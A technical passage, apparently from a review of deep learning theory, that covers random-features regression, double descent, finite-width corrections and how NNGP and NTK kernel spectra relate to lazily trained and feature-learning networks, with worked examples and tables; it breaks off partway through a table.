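The inverse matrix divides the component of y along each eigenvector, including any label noise, by λ + σ². The test error is an average of squares, so it involves both 1/(λ + σ²) and 1/(λ + σ²)².

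Theorem 3 of El Harzli and colleagues expresses this as a formula. When n, N and d grow together, the test error tends to

E = D + A g₁ + C g₁² + B g₂

where g₁ is the mean of 1/(λ + σ²) over the feature spectrum and g₂ is the mean of 1/(λ + σ²)². According to the theorem, the coefficients A, B, C and D stay bounded and B is not zero. It gives no formulas for them. They depend on the target function, the label noise and the eigenfunctions, and also on γ and ψ. A formula of the same form, with different A and D, gives the error of a random draw from the Gaussian process posterior instead of its mean.

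### Double descent

Double descent is a pattern in test error as network size increases and the training set stays fixed. The error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, which is the size at which the network can just fit every training label, and then falls again. If only the readout learns, the threshold is usually at N = n, or γ = 1, because n independent features can fit any n labels. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, trained readouts on random features of 5000 MNIST images with binary labels, and the test error peaked at a width of about 5000.

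Corollary 1 of El Harzli and colleagues derives the peak from Theorem 3. Without a ridge, the test error has three limits:

- As γ → ∞, with very few neurons per example, it tends to D.
- As γ → 1 from either side, it diverges.
- As γ → 0, it tends to a finite value, which the formula gives when g₁ and g₂ are means over the NNGP spectrum.

For any kernel, the Marchenko–Pastur map extends the spectrum down to zero at γ = 1, and g₂ becomes infinite. A ridge keeps g₂ finite because λ + σ² is never smaller than σ². The three limits establish a peak at the threshold but not the first descent, which would not occur if the labels were pure noise.

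The corollary also requires the means of 1/λ and 1/λ² over the NNGP spectrum to be finite. El Harzli and colleagues assume this in their appendix proof but leave it out of the corollary's statement. The condition fails if the kernel matrix has many eigenvalues at or near zero, as it does for a linear network with more examples (n) than input dimensions (d). Once the network's width N reaches d, its features can produce every linear function of the input. Without a ridge, the readout then makes the same predictions at every larger width, so the error has no peak at N = n.

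### How large the effect is

For γ below 1 and an NNGP spectrum bounded away from zero, the Marchenko–Pastur equation gives both means exactly. Its unknown, S(z), is the average of 1/(λ − z), so S(0) is the mean of 1/λ and the derivative S′(0) is the mean of 1/λ². Let m₁ and m₂ be the same two means over the NNGP spectrum. At z = 0 the equation reduces to

mean of 1/λ = m₁ / (1 − γ)

Differentiating both sides of the equation and then setting z = 0 gives

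mean of 1/λ² = m₂ / (1 − γ)² + γ m₁² / (1 − γ)³

If the kernel matrix is the identity, m₁ and m₂ are both 1 and the results are as follows:

| γ | Neurons per example | Mean of 1/λ | Mean of 1/λ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 | 1000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

With ten neurons per example, the mean of 1/λ is within about 11% of its kernel value, even though the eigenvalues λ still range from 0.47 to 1.73.

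The test error rises less steeply near the threshold than the last column suggests. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, studied features that are independent draws from a Gaussian process. For N ≥ n and no ridge, they proved that the prediction, averaged over the random features, equals the kernel's own prediction. Finite width therefore adds only variance. Combining their expression for this variance with the standard formula for the mean of an inverse Wishart matrix gives

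extra error at x = V(x) · yᵀK∞⁻¹y / (N − n − 1)

Here K∞ is the NNGP matrix and V(x) is the Gaussian process's posterior variance at x, which measures how uncertain its prediction is there. If we treat the ReLU features of the 100 orthogonal inputs as Gaussian and label half of the inputs +1 and half −1, V is 0.344 for another orthogonal input, and the extra error is 1.02 with 200 neurons, 0.11 with 1000 and 0.01 with 10,000. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

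For large n, the extra error is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), so it diverges like 1/(1 − γ) as γ approaches 1. The mean of 1/λ² diverges faster, like 1/(1 − γ)³. The extra error grows more slowly because k(x) depends on the same features as K. The component of k(x) along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue λ is therefore at most of order √λ, which cancels one factor of 1/λ in the squared error.

This exposes a gap in the argument for Corollary 1, which assumes that B stays away from zero. A linear network with n < d and Gaussian inputs has exactly Gaussian features, so the formula for the extra error applies to it. If B stayed away from zero for this network, the error would diverge like 1/(1 − γ)³, but it does not diverge at that rate. The error still diverges at γ = 1, as the corollary states, but its size near the threshold does not follow from g₂ alone.

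### Finite width as extra ridge

With a positive ridge, the average prediction of random finite networks no longer equals the kernel's prediction with the same ridge. Jacot and colleagues proved that it is close to the kernel's prediction with a larger ridge, κ, which solves

κ = σ² + (κ/N) Σ xᵢ/(xᵢ + κ)

where the xᵢ are the n eigenvalues of the NNGP matrix. The sum is the effective dimension D(κ) from the previous section, so the equation also reads κ = σ²/(1 − D(κ)/N). It is the Marchenko–Pastur equation in another form: at z = −σ², the factor 1 − γ − γzS(z) equals σ²/κ. The distortion of the spectrum and the extra ridge are therefore two descriptions of the same effect.

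The increase in the ridge depends on how D(κ) compares with the number of neurons. Consider two cases with 100 neurons, 1000 examples (so γ is 10) and σ² = 0.5, again treating the features as Gaussian. For the points on a circle, where D is about 7, κ is 0.54. For 1000 orthogonal inputs, κ is 3.65, more than seven times the original ridge.

As σ² goes to zero, κ also goes to zero if N > n. If N < n, κ tends to the positive value at which D(κ) = N, so a narrow network behaves as if it had a ridge even without an explicit one. Anyone who uses random features to approximate kernel regression with a chosen ridge κ needs a smaller explicit ridge, κ(1 − D(κ)/N). If N is below D(κ), no positive ridge will give the right result.

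Jacot and colleagues tested the equation on 100 MNIST images of the digits 7 and 9. The average predictor had almost the same test error as kernel regression with ridge κ, across a range of widths and ridges. They drew the features from a Gaussian process with a standard kernel, so the test did not involve a neural network.

A single network also has variance around the average prediction. Jacot and colleagues bound this variance by a constant times yᵀK∞⁻¹y/N. For noiseless labels from a sufficiently smooth target, yᵀK∞⁻¹y stays bounded as n grows, so the variance falls as 1/N. With label noise, yᵀK∞⁻¹y grows in proportion to n, so the bound stops shrinking when n and N grow together. *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023) finds a separate variance term that remains in the proportional regime and can make random features worse than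 kernel regression. Averaging the predictions of many networks removes this term and the double-descent peak with it.

### Treating eigenfunctions as random numbers

To get a numerical prediction from Theorem 3, El Harzli and colleagues had to estimate its coefficients, which depend on the eigenfunctions. They assumed spectral universality, meaning that the eigenfunctions' values at the data points behave like independent Gaussian random variables.

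They then compared predicted and simulated test errors over a range of widths. The agreement was very good for a linear network with isotropic Gaussian inputs, as expected, since the assumption is exact in that case. They describe the agreement as reasonable for ReLU networks on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, where the predicted curve had the right shape, including the peak, but not quite the right values.

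The MNIST test has several weak points. El Harzli and colleagues estimated the spectrum from only 300 examples, which they name as a main source of error. The kernel was also an estimate, as in their test of the spectrum. They replaced the eigenfunctions with random numbers drawn independently of the labels, so the test could not capture how the labels align with the real eigenfunctions. In the appendix, individual kernel entries also match the values implied by the assumption less well for ReLU on MNIST than for the linear network.

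El Harzli and colleagues cite the correct prediction of double descent as evidence that the spectrum alone drives it. But test error peaks near N = n in almost any model in which N features must fit n labels. A more demanding test would compare the errors at two or ten neurons per example, where the shape of the NNGP spectrum matters.

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, make the weaker assumption that replacing the eigenfunctions with Gaussian numbers leaves the expected training and test errors unchanged. They make the same replacement for the functions of the random weights that generate the features. They computed the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from the full CIFAR-10 dataset, then predicted the errors of random ReLU features trained on 256 images. The predictions very closely matched the measured errors at many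 widths.

The weaker assumption can hold when the stronger one is clearly false. On the circle, the eigenfunctions are a constant and the sines and cosines of multiples of the angle. Every diagonal entry of the ReLU kernel is exactly 0.5, but with Gaussian eigenfunctions these entries would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.38. This mismatch can still have little effect on the test error. If a kernel's only eigenfunction is the constant, the readout averages n noisy labels, and its squared error is the noise variance divided by n. With a Gaussian eigenfunction the divisor is n − 2, which makes the error about 2% larger for 100 examples.

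In other cases the predicted error is badly wrong. For the earlier example of 300 inputs with a large common component, the theory predicts that error peaks at 300 neurons. But nearly half of the real network's ReLU neurons are inactive on these inputs, so its error should peak at nearly 600 neurons, when it has 300 working features.

Proofs exist for particular distributions of data and weights. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) compares the assumptions of several studies of random features. Some assume that the data and weights are both Gaussian, and others that both are uniform on a sphere. The paper adopts an intermediate condition, a concentration inequality that limits how far certain functions of the data and weights stray from their means. None of these assumptions is easy to check for a real dataset, so comparing predicted and measured errors directly, as was done on CIFAR-10,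 probably gives better evidence.

### Two targets on one kernel

Test error depends on the target as well as the kernel's spectrum, so even a perfect spectral match does not determine it. An example is the infinite-width ReLU kernel on 1000 evenly spaced points on a circle, with σ² = 0.5 and no label noise. The target cos θ, where θ is the angle, lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 125. The readout recovers all but 0.4% of its amplitude, so the squared error is less than 0.002% of the target's variance. For the target cos 8θ, the eigenvalue is 0.05, the readout recovers only 9% of the amplitude, and the squared error is over 80% of the variance. The spectrum, g₁ and g₂ are the same for both targets, so the target can affect the error only through the coefficients in Theorem 3.

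Simon and colleagues give a formula with the target's contribution written out. Let xᵢ now be the kernel's Mercer eigenvalues, vᵢ the target's coefficients on the corresponding eigenfunctions, and s² the variance of the label noise. At infinite width, the formula is

test error ≈ ( Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + s² ) / ( 1 − Σ Lᵢ²/n ), with Lᵢ = xᵢ/(xᵢ + τ)

The constant τ solves n = Σ Lᵢ + σ²/τ, where Lᵢ is the learnability of eigenfunction i. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the target's component along that eigenfunction that the readout recovers. The spectrum, n and the ridge determine every Lᵢ, and the target determines how much each one affects the test error. At finite width, the formula is longer, and the Lᵢ add up to at most the smaller of n and N, so learning one eigenfunction better leaves less of that total for the others.

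Simon and colleagues also consider eigenvalues that fall as i^(−α) and squared target coefficients that fall as i^(−β). With no noise and no ridge, the test error falls as n^(−(β−1)) if β is less than 2α + 1, so within this range the rate does not depend on α.

Small training sets show the same dependence on alignment. Bachmann and colleagues study the leave-one-out error, which is found by training the readout on all examples but one, measuring the error on the one left out, and averaging over all such choices. With no ridge and a full-rank K, the error on example i is the i-th entry of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, so it depends on the eigenvalues, eigenvectors and labels. If K has exactly one zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector u, the error is (u · y)/uᵢ, and the other eigenvalues have no effect.

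For example, the network with three inputs and two neurons from the first section has eigenvalues 3, 2 and 0, and its u is proportional to (1, 1, −2). For the labels (1, −1, 0), the readout predicts every left-out label perfectly, but only because these labels are exactly perpendicular to u, so u · y is zero. For the labels (1, 1, −2), the errors are 6, 6 and −3. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out error diverges at the interpolation threshold as n grows, under the assumption that the eigenvectors point in uniformly random directions.

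### Corrections beyond the mean kernel

Predictions depend on the inverse of the feature Gram matrix, so the average error depends on both the mean of that matrix and how its entries fluctuate together. Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, derives the leading correction for a fixed training set and a fixed positive ridge. This correction shrinks as 1/N, and the remainder shrinks at least as fast as N^(−3/2).

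The correction to the training error depends only on covariances between entries of the training Gram matrix. The correction to the test error also depends on covariances between those entries and the entries of k(x). Kim proves that no formula based on the training inputs alone can replace these additional covariances, even if it uses the full training spectrum and its eigenvectors. The proof compares two feature maps that agree on every training input. At one new input, the first map gives zero features and the second copies the features of a training example. The two networks therefore have the same training Gram matrix, including its fluctuations, but different test errors.

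Kim tested the correction on 32 one-dimensional inputs, using networks with widths from 256 to 2048, one to five hidden layers, and tanh or ReLU activations. At a ridge of 0.1, the correction reduced the gap between predicted and simulated errors in all 126 comparisons, by a factor of at least 10 and typically about 70. When Kim left out the covariances that involve test inputs, the correction moved the predicted test error in the wrong direction, and the gap was 2.6 to 4.1 times as large as with no correction.

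The experiments also show that a small γ does not guarantee a small correction. γ was between 1/8 and 1/64, yet the expansion broke down for the narrower networks at the smallest ridge, 0.001. The leading correction is unreliable when the size of the fluctuations is near or above 1 after multiplication by (K̄ + σ²I)⁻¹, where K̄ is the mean Gram matrix. One-dimensional inputs give the kernel many tiny eigenvalues, so with a small ridge this multiplication makes even slight fluctuations large. These results hold for a fixed number of examples and do not cover the proportional regime.

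### When infinite width is best

Simon and colleagues prove that, under their formula for the test error, adding random features or examples strictly lowers the error if the best ridge is chosen each time and the kernel can learn some part of the target. Greater width therefore always helps, and the infinite-width kernel has the lowest error. The proof is rigorous, but the derivation of the formula is not, because it relies on the universality assumption. The result compares random features of one type at different widths, so other features may still do better than all of them.

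Test error can improve very little beyond a certain width. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), the test error in its high-dimensional setting falls until N is about n. Once N reaches n^(1+δ), for any small positive δ, the error matches that of the infinite-width kernel to leading order.

With a fixed ridge, widening a network can raise its test error, most clearly as the width approaches the interpolation threshold. Noise can also make a narrow network the best choice. If the labels are pure noise and there is no ridge, every network does worse than predicting zero, so the best width is zero. A narrow network has a larger effective ridge, which helps if the explicit ridge is too small.

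Whether zero ridge is a good choice depends on the noise and the target. Mei and Montanari's *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) finds that, for very wide networks in the proportional regime, zero ridge is optimal only if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a critical value. For power-law spectra at infinite width, Simon and colleagues show that zero ridge is optimal if the noise variance, divided by the test error without noise or ridge, is at most (β − α)/(α(α − 1)). With α = 1.5 and β = 2, this limit is 0.67. With the same spectrum and β = 1.2, the limit is negative, so some ridge helps even with noiseless labels. At the best ridge, the training error is then a quarter of the test error.

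In their experiments with convolutional NTKs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), a ridge near zero gave the lowest test error. Fitting a power law to the kernel matrix's eigenvalues did not give a reliable estimate of α, because the limited number of examples distorted the eigenvalues. Summing 1/λ over the eigenvalues worked better. The reciprocal of this sum falls as n^(−α), so they computed it for training sets of different sizes and read α from the slope on a log-log plot.

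## Training that leaves the feature spectrum unchanged

In lazy training, gradient descent trains every layer but barely changes the features, so the results on random features extend to these networks. However, a lazily trained network's predictions differ from the NNGP's, even if its features have the NNGP spectrum.

### Many small moves

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output is the sum of vᵢφᵢ(x) divided by √N. This factor also appears in the gradient, so each weight moves by only about 1/√N while the network fits a fixed set of examples. The effects of these moves add up differently in the output and in the features:

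1. The output depends on each weight with a slope of order 1/√N, so one weight's move changes the output by about 1/N.
2. All the moves follow the gradient and push the output in the same direction. Together, N of them change it by an amount of order 1, which is enough to fit the labels.
3. A feature φᵢ(x) depends only on its own neuron's weights, so it changes by about 1/√N.
4. An entry of the feature Gram matrix averages over neurons. The change in φᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so most of the changes cancel and the entry changes by only about 1/N.

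*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) uses a linear network that is small enough to solve exactly. It has a single input, x = 1, with the label 0. The features are the hidden weights uᵢ, the output is the sum of uᵢvᵢ divided by √N, and the Gram matrix has one entry, the average of uᵢ². If this average and the average of vᵢ² both start at 1, the output also starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.5, one step of gradient descent has the following effect:

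| Neurons | Typical move of a weight | Output after the step | Gram matrix entry after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9925 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.999925 |

The output reaches its target almost exactly at both widths. With standard Gaussian weights, the entry would typically start about 0.14 away from its infinite-width value for 100 neurons and 0.014 away for 10,000. Training therefore changes the entry much less than the random draw of the initial weights would.

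### Scaling with width

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved that fully connected networks of any depth train lazily if they are wide enough. Throughout training, the network's outputs stay within order 1/√N of those of its linear approximation at initialisation, and the NTK stays equally close to its initial value. The theorem covers training with squared error on a fixed set of examples. It requires an activation function whose slope changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU, and an infinite-width NTK matrix with no zero eigenvalues. The learning rate must be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of that matrix. For the 100 orthogonal inputs of earlier sections, the ReLU NTK has eigenvalues 0.84 and 16.8, so the limit would be about 0.11.

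They also measured the changes in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST images:

| Quantity | Relative change during training |
|---|---|
| First-layer weights and readout weights | about 1/√N |
| Weights between hidden layers | about 1/N |
| Feature Gram matrix and NTK | at most of order 1/√N, in practice closer to 1/N |

A finite network's kernel at initialisation has a random error of order 1/√N. This explains another of their findings, that a network's own initial NTK predicted its training more accurately than the infinite-width NTK did.

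Whether training leaves the feature spectrum nearly unchanged depends on the labels as well as the width. In the linear approximation, and ignoring the initial output, the squared distance the weights move to fit labels y is yᵀΘ⁻¹y, where Θ is the NTK matrix. For 1000 points on a circle, the NTK eigenvalue is 250 for cos θ and 1.7 for cos 8θ, so fitting cos 8θ moves the weights about 12 times as far. The leading correction to the NTK in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* likewise contains each component of the initial error divided by its eigenvalue. A width that is large enough for one target may therefore be too small for another. Larger training sets also require more width. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation grew as they increased the training set from 32 to 4096 examples.

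Whether features change also depends on how the output is scaled. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, contrast the factor 1/√N with the factor 1/N. With a suitably rescaled learning rate, the 1/N factor lets features change even at infinite width. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that networks in practice are often far from the lazy limit.

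### When the number of examples grows with the width

A fixed dataset leaves out the proportional regime, where n, N and d grow together. The network then has more labels to fit as it widens, and the weights have to travel a total distance of order √n. Wang and colleagues proved two results for this regime, both under the following conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer and no biases.
- Gradient descent on the full training set trains the hidden layer, while the readout weights stay fixed and have size at most 1.
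- The activation function is nonlinear, has mean zero for Gaussian inputs, and has bounded first and second derivatives.
- The inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors, and the labels are a Lipschitz function of the input plus noise.

Their Lemma 4.1 bounds how much the feature Gram matrix changes early in training. After any fixed number of steps, with a learning rate that does not grow with n, the change has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most C/n. No eigenvalue can move by more than this norm, so the bound applies to the outlier eigenvalues as well as the bulk.

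However, the network has learned almost nothing by then, so it is unsurprising that its features have not changed. The loss is an average over n examples, so one step with learning rate η removes only a fraction ηλ/n of the error along an NTK eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. For n = 2000, η = 5 and λ = 1, this is 0.25% per step. The appendix shows that the outputs change by at most order 1/√n in this phase.

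Corollary 4.3 is more informative because it holds until the training loss reaches zero. It allows a learning rate as large as a small constant times n, but it also requires the fixed readout weights to be random with mean zero and N/d to exceed an unspecified threshold. Under these conditions, the Frobenius norm of the change in the Gram matrix stays below some constant R at every step, however large n is.

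This is enough to preserve the bulk, because the squared shifts of all the eigenvalues add up to at most R². If R is 2, at most 400 eigenvalues can move by more than 0.1. That could be a fifth of the spectrum for 2000 examples but at most 0.04% for a million, so the limiting histogram is the same before and after training.

The bound still allows a few eigenvalues to move far, so the corollary does not rule out outliers such as the one that large steps produced. With R = 2, one eigenvalue could rise from 0.5 to 2.5, and if its eigenvector matched the labels, a readout would fit them five times as fast. Wang and colleagues add that convergence with an unchanged bulk does not prove that a network is still lazy.

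Simulations suggest that some of the conditions are stricter than necessary. When Wang and colleagues trained both layers with 0.8 neurons per example, the change in the Gram matrix stayed of order 1 with up to 11,000 examples. But the readout weights changed by a constant fraction of their size, and the change in the NTK was no longer clearly bounded. Even Adam left the spectra unchanged when it trained only the hidden layer with a small learning rate.

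### From the trained features to the NNGP

Corollary 4.3 compares the trained features only with the same network's random features, so relating them to the NNGP kernel also requires the finite-width results. In the proportional regime, the spectrum of the random features is the NNGP spectrum transformed by the Marchenko–Pastur map with ratio γ. Lazy training preserves the bulk of this spectrum, so the trained bulk is given by the same map and approaches the NNGP spectrum itself only if γ is also small.

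Lazy training neither adds to the distortion from finite width nor removes it.

Training also changes individual entries of the Gram matrix much less than finite width does. If R is 2 and n is 2000, training changes a typical entry by about 0.001, whereas the sampling error with 1500 neurons is about 0.026 standard deviations of one neuron's contribution. For the bulk of a lazily trained network, finite width causes much more error than training.

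### One kernel for the features, another for the predictions

It is tempting to conclude that a lazily trained network whose features match the NNGP kernel also predicts like the NNGP. Let K be the NNGP kernel and Θ the NTK, both at infinite width, and let X be the training inputs. Without a ridge, the prediction at a new input x, averaged over random initial weights, is

- K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y if training changes only the readout
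- Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y if training changes every layer.

The second formula contains the NTK because the small changes in the features still affect the output. Each feature changes by only about 1/√N, but the readout adds up N of these changes with matching signs. The Gram matrix averages them with random signs, so it barely changes.

For one ReLU layer without biases, and inputs of length one at an angle θ to each other, K is the arc-cosine kernel, and the NTK adds a second term:

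Θ = K + (π − θ) cos θ / 2π

Suppose there are two training inputs in the plane, at 0° with label 1 and at 90° with label −1. The diagonal entries are 0.5 for K and 1 for Θ, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.159 for both. The two formulas fit the training labels exactly but disagree elsewhere:

| New input | Readout only (NNGP) | All layers (NTK) |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | −1.04 | −0.84 |
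| 180° | −0.47 | −0.19 |

In both cases, the feature Gram matrix of a very wide network has eigenvalues close to 0.659 and 0.341 after training, as the NNGP kernel predicts, so measuring the features more precisely would not show which predictor the network follows.

Lee and colleagues saw the same kind of difference when they trained 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of 8192 neurons, on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the networks' outputs followed the NTK formulas throughout training. The NNGP's predictions were similar but noticeably different.

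The gap between the NNGP kernel and the NTK widens with depth. In the recursion that Huang and Deng give, each new layer multiplies the previous NTK by a factor that depends on the activation function's slope, then adds that layer's NNGP kernel. For a ReLU network without biases and with σ_w² = 2 in every layer, the factor is 1 on the diagonal, so all layers contribute equally to the diagonal. The readout's share of the NTK diagonal is one half with one hidden layer and one eleventh with ten.

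With random high-dimensional inputs and one ReLU layer, El Karoui's approximation reduces both the NNGP kernel and the NTK to a constant, a linear term and a multiple of the identity. The linear and identity coefficients are 0.25 and 0.091 for the NNGP and 0.5 and 0.341 for the NTK. Both predictors are then linear, and the identity term acts as a ridge. Relative to the linear term, this ridge is 0.36 for the NNGP and 0.68 for the NTK, so the fully trained network shrinks its predictions more than the NNGP does.

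### Noisy labels and random starting functions

The formulas above fit every label exactly, including its noise, and they average over the random function the network computes before training. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) dealt with both limitations in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*.

For noise, they add a penalty of β/2 times the squared distance between the weights and their initial values. Earlier work had used this penalty but assumed, without proof, that the network stays close to its linear approximation. The usual proof relies on the training error falling exponentially to zero, which no longer happens with the penalty. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show instead that the gradient of the penalised loss falls exponentially, which keeps the total movement of the weights bounded as the width grows. In the limit, a network that starts from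 the function f₀ ends up predicting

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) (Θ(X, X) + βI)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

So β plays the role of the noise variance σ² in kernel regression. The theorem also bounds the change in the network's gradients. The gradients with respect to the readout weights are the features divided by √N, so the feature Gram matrix stays close to its initial value here too. With β above zero, the NTK matrix may even have zero eigenvalues. (The penalty pulls the weights towards their initial values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero.)

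With a ridge, the choice of kernel can decide whether the network learns a pattern at all. For 1000 evenly spaced points on a circle, one ReLU layer and a ridge of 0.5, the two kernels give:

| Target | NNGP eigenvalue | NTK eigenvalue | Recovered by readout only | Recovered by all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ | 125 | 250 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| cos 2θ | 22.5 | 79 | 98% | 99% |
| cos 4θ | 0.90 | 8.6 | 64% | 94% |
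| cos 8θ | 0.05 | 1.7 | 9% | 77% |

These are infinite-width values, and the proof does not cover ReLU. Still, for a lazily trained network learning cos 8θ, the NNGP spectrum would predict an error of over 80% of the target's variance, whereas the NTK gives about 5%.

The starting function f₀ can matter as much as the kernel. In the two-input example without a penalty, the average prediction at 180° is −0.19, but individual networks vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.68. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues remove this variation by subtracting the initial network's output from the trained network's and adding any chosen function m(x). At infinite width, the result no longer depends on the random weights and equals the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ and prior mean m. The method requires storing a second copy of the weights.

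In tests of the theory on synthetic data and three standard regression datasets, the trained networks' weights and predictions both moved closer to those of kernel regression with the NTK as width increased.

### When training gives the NNGP's predictions

If training changes only the readout, the hidden weights contribute nothing to the NTK, which then equals the NNGP kernel. Lee and colleagues show that a very wide random network trained this way to convergence, without a ridge, is a sample from the NNGP posterior, so such networks match the posterior's full distribution as well as its mean. In the two-input example, their predictions at 180° have a mean of −0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.67, the same as the posterior's.

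Full lazy training has no such interpretation. Its average prediction is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel, but that posterior's standard deviation at 180° is 0.99, compared with 0.68 for the trained networks. Linear networks without biases are a partial exception, because their NTK and NNGP kernels are proportional and so give the same average prediction when there is no ridge.

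The choice of learning rates can also turn full training into readout training. In the standard parameterisation, the factor 1/√N scales the initial weights instead of the output, and the learning rate has to shrink as 1/N. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues point out that if all weights share one learning rate, the first layer and the biases do not train in the infinite-width limit. With a single hidden layer and no biases, only the readout trains, so the network makes the NNGP's predictions even though gradient descent nominally trains every weight. In deeper networks, the layers between the first and the readout still learn, and the NNGP formula does not apply.

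At infinite width, sampling all the weights from their Bayesian posterior also gives the NNGP's predictions. Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky's *Unified theoretical framework for wide neural network learning dynamics* connects this case with the NTK by adding a little noise to gradient descent.

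## Training that changes the feature spectrum

Training leaves the feature spectrum almost unchanged only for certain learning rates, optimisers and scalings. Otherwise, it can separate a few eigenvalues from the bulk or stretch the whole bulk, in ways that depend on the labels. The NNGP kernel depends only on the inputs and the architecture, so it cannot predict these changes, however wide the network is.

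### One network trained four ways

Wang and colleagues trained their network of 1500 tanh neurons four times from the same initial weights, on 2000 Gaussian inputs. Each label was a smooth, ReLU-like function of β · x for a fixed direction β, plus noise and a small term proportional to the squared length of x. As a benchmark, they used kernel regression with the network's initial NTK, which gives the predictions of exactly lazy training.

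| Training | Learning rate | Test error | R² | Feature spectrum afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5.0 | 0.364 | 0.64 | Bulk unchanged |
| SGD, small steps | 0.1 | 0.369 | 0.61 | Bulk unchanged |
| SGD, large steps | 22 | 0.238 | 0.76 | Bulk plus one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | 0.79 | Heavy tail |
| Lazy benchmark | – | 0.319 | 0.68 | – |

The large-step run moved only one of 2000 eigenvalues, yet its test error was 35% lower than the small-step run's and 25% lower than the benchmark. The new outlier's eigenvector aligned strongly with the labels, and the leading direction of the trained weights aligned with β. The bulk of the NTK spectrum changed in this run, but the bulk of the feature spectrum did not.

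The two runs that left the spectrum unchanged had errors about 15% above the benchmark. Wang and colleagues take the unchanged spectra as a sign that these networks were still lazy, but an exactly lazy network would have matched the benchmark. Unless the gap is random variation between runs, it means that a network can keep its initial spectrum and still predict differently from its initial kernel.

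To find out when the outlier appears, they retrained the network with SGD at a range of learning rates, each time until the training loss fell below 0.00001. Below a threshold learning rate, the largest eigenvalue stayed at the edge of the initial bulk and its eigenvector was only weakly aligned with the labels. Above it, both the eigenvalue and the alignment rose. This resembles the spiked covariance theory described earlier, in which an outlier is visible only if the signal is strong enough. Full-batch gradient descent behaved the same way. It also produced an outlier in the weights at the largest learning rate that still converged, so the first row of the table describes gradient descent at a learning rate of 5, not gradient descent in general.

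The optimiser alone doesn't determine the shape either. In further runs with a different activation function and target, Adam with a learning rate of 0.002 gave a single outlier and a test error of 0.240. Four passes over the data with Adam at 0.09, followed by small-step SGD, gave a heavy tail and an error of 0.225. AdaGrad, another adaptive optimiser, gave a heavy tail and an error of 0.236. In these runs, test error was only slightly lower with a heavy tail than with one well-aligned outlier.

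Fan and Wang had earlier trained a deeper network, with three hidden layers of 800 neurons, on 1000 inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 800 dimensions. The labels again depended on a single direction. After 300 passes with Adam, R² on new inputs was 0.81. The bulk of the feature spectrum had stretched beyond the shape their theorem gives for random weights, and large outliers had appeared. The top two eigenvectors accounted for 96% of the variance of the labels, compared with about 0.2% for two random directions out of 1000. A new readout trained on these features would learn nearly all of the target very quickly, along two directions whose large eigenvalues are absent from the NNGP spectrum.

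### Why a gradient step creates an outlier

Take a network with one hidden layer, whose output is the sum of vᵢφ(wᵢ · x) divided by √N. One full-batch gradient step on half the mean squared error, with learning rate η, moves the weights of neuron i by

Δwᵢ = (ηvᵢ/√N) × average over training examples of (y − f(x)) φ′(wᵢ · x) x

The slope φ′(wᵢ · x) varies between neurons and inputs. Replacing it with its average, b, gives

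Δwᵢ ≈ (ηb vᵢ/√N) s, where s is the average of (y − f(x)) x

Because the vector s is the same for every neuron, all neurons move along one line, by amounts proportional to their readout weights, and the change in the weight matrix has rank one. The variation of the slope around b pushes different neurons in different directions, so it does not build up along any single one. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the rank-one approximation holds for the first step and that the isolated direction it produces in the weights aligns with the linear part of the target.

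If the output starts near zero and the target is g(β · x) with Gaussian inputs, the average of yx approaches cβ as the training set grows, where c is the average slope of g. A finite training set adds noise to s. For a noiseless linear target and two examples per input dimension, the cosine between s and β is about 0.82. If c is zero, as it is for the target (β · x)², the first step contains only this noise. If b is zero, the rank-one term vanishes.

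The rank-one change in the weights can produce several outliers in the features. After the step, neuron i receives wᵢ · x plus a multiple of vᵢ(s · x). Expanding φ in powers of the second term, and averaging its derivatives, adds one rank-one matrix for each power: one proportional to s · x, one to (s · x)², and so on. Each power is smaller than the one before, and it becomes visible only if it exceeds the noise in the bulk. Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, work out how many terms are visible when the step size, in their scaling, grows as n^α:

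| α | Outliers | Functions of the input they represent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | s · x |
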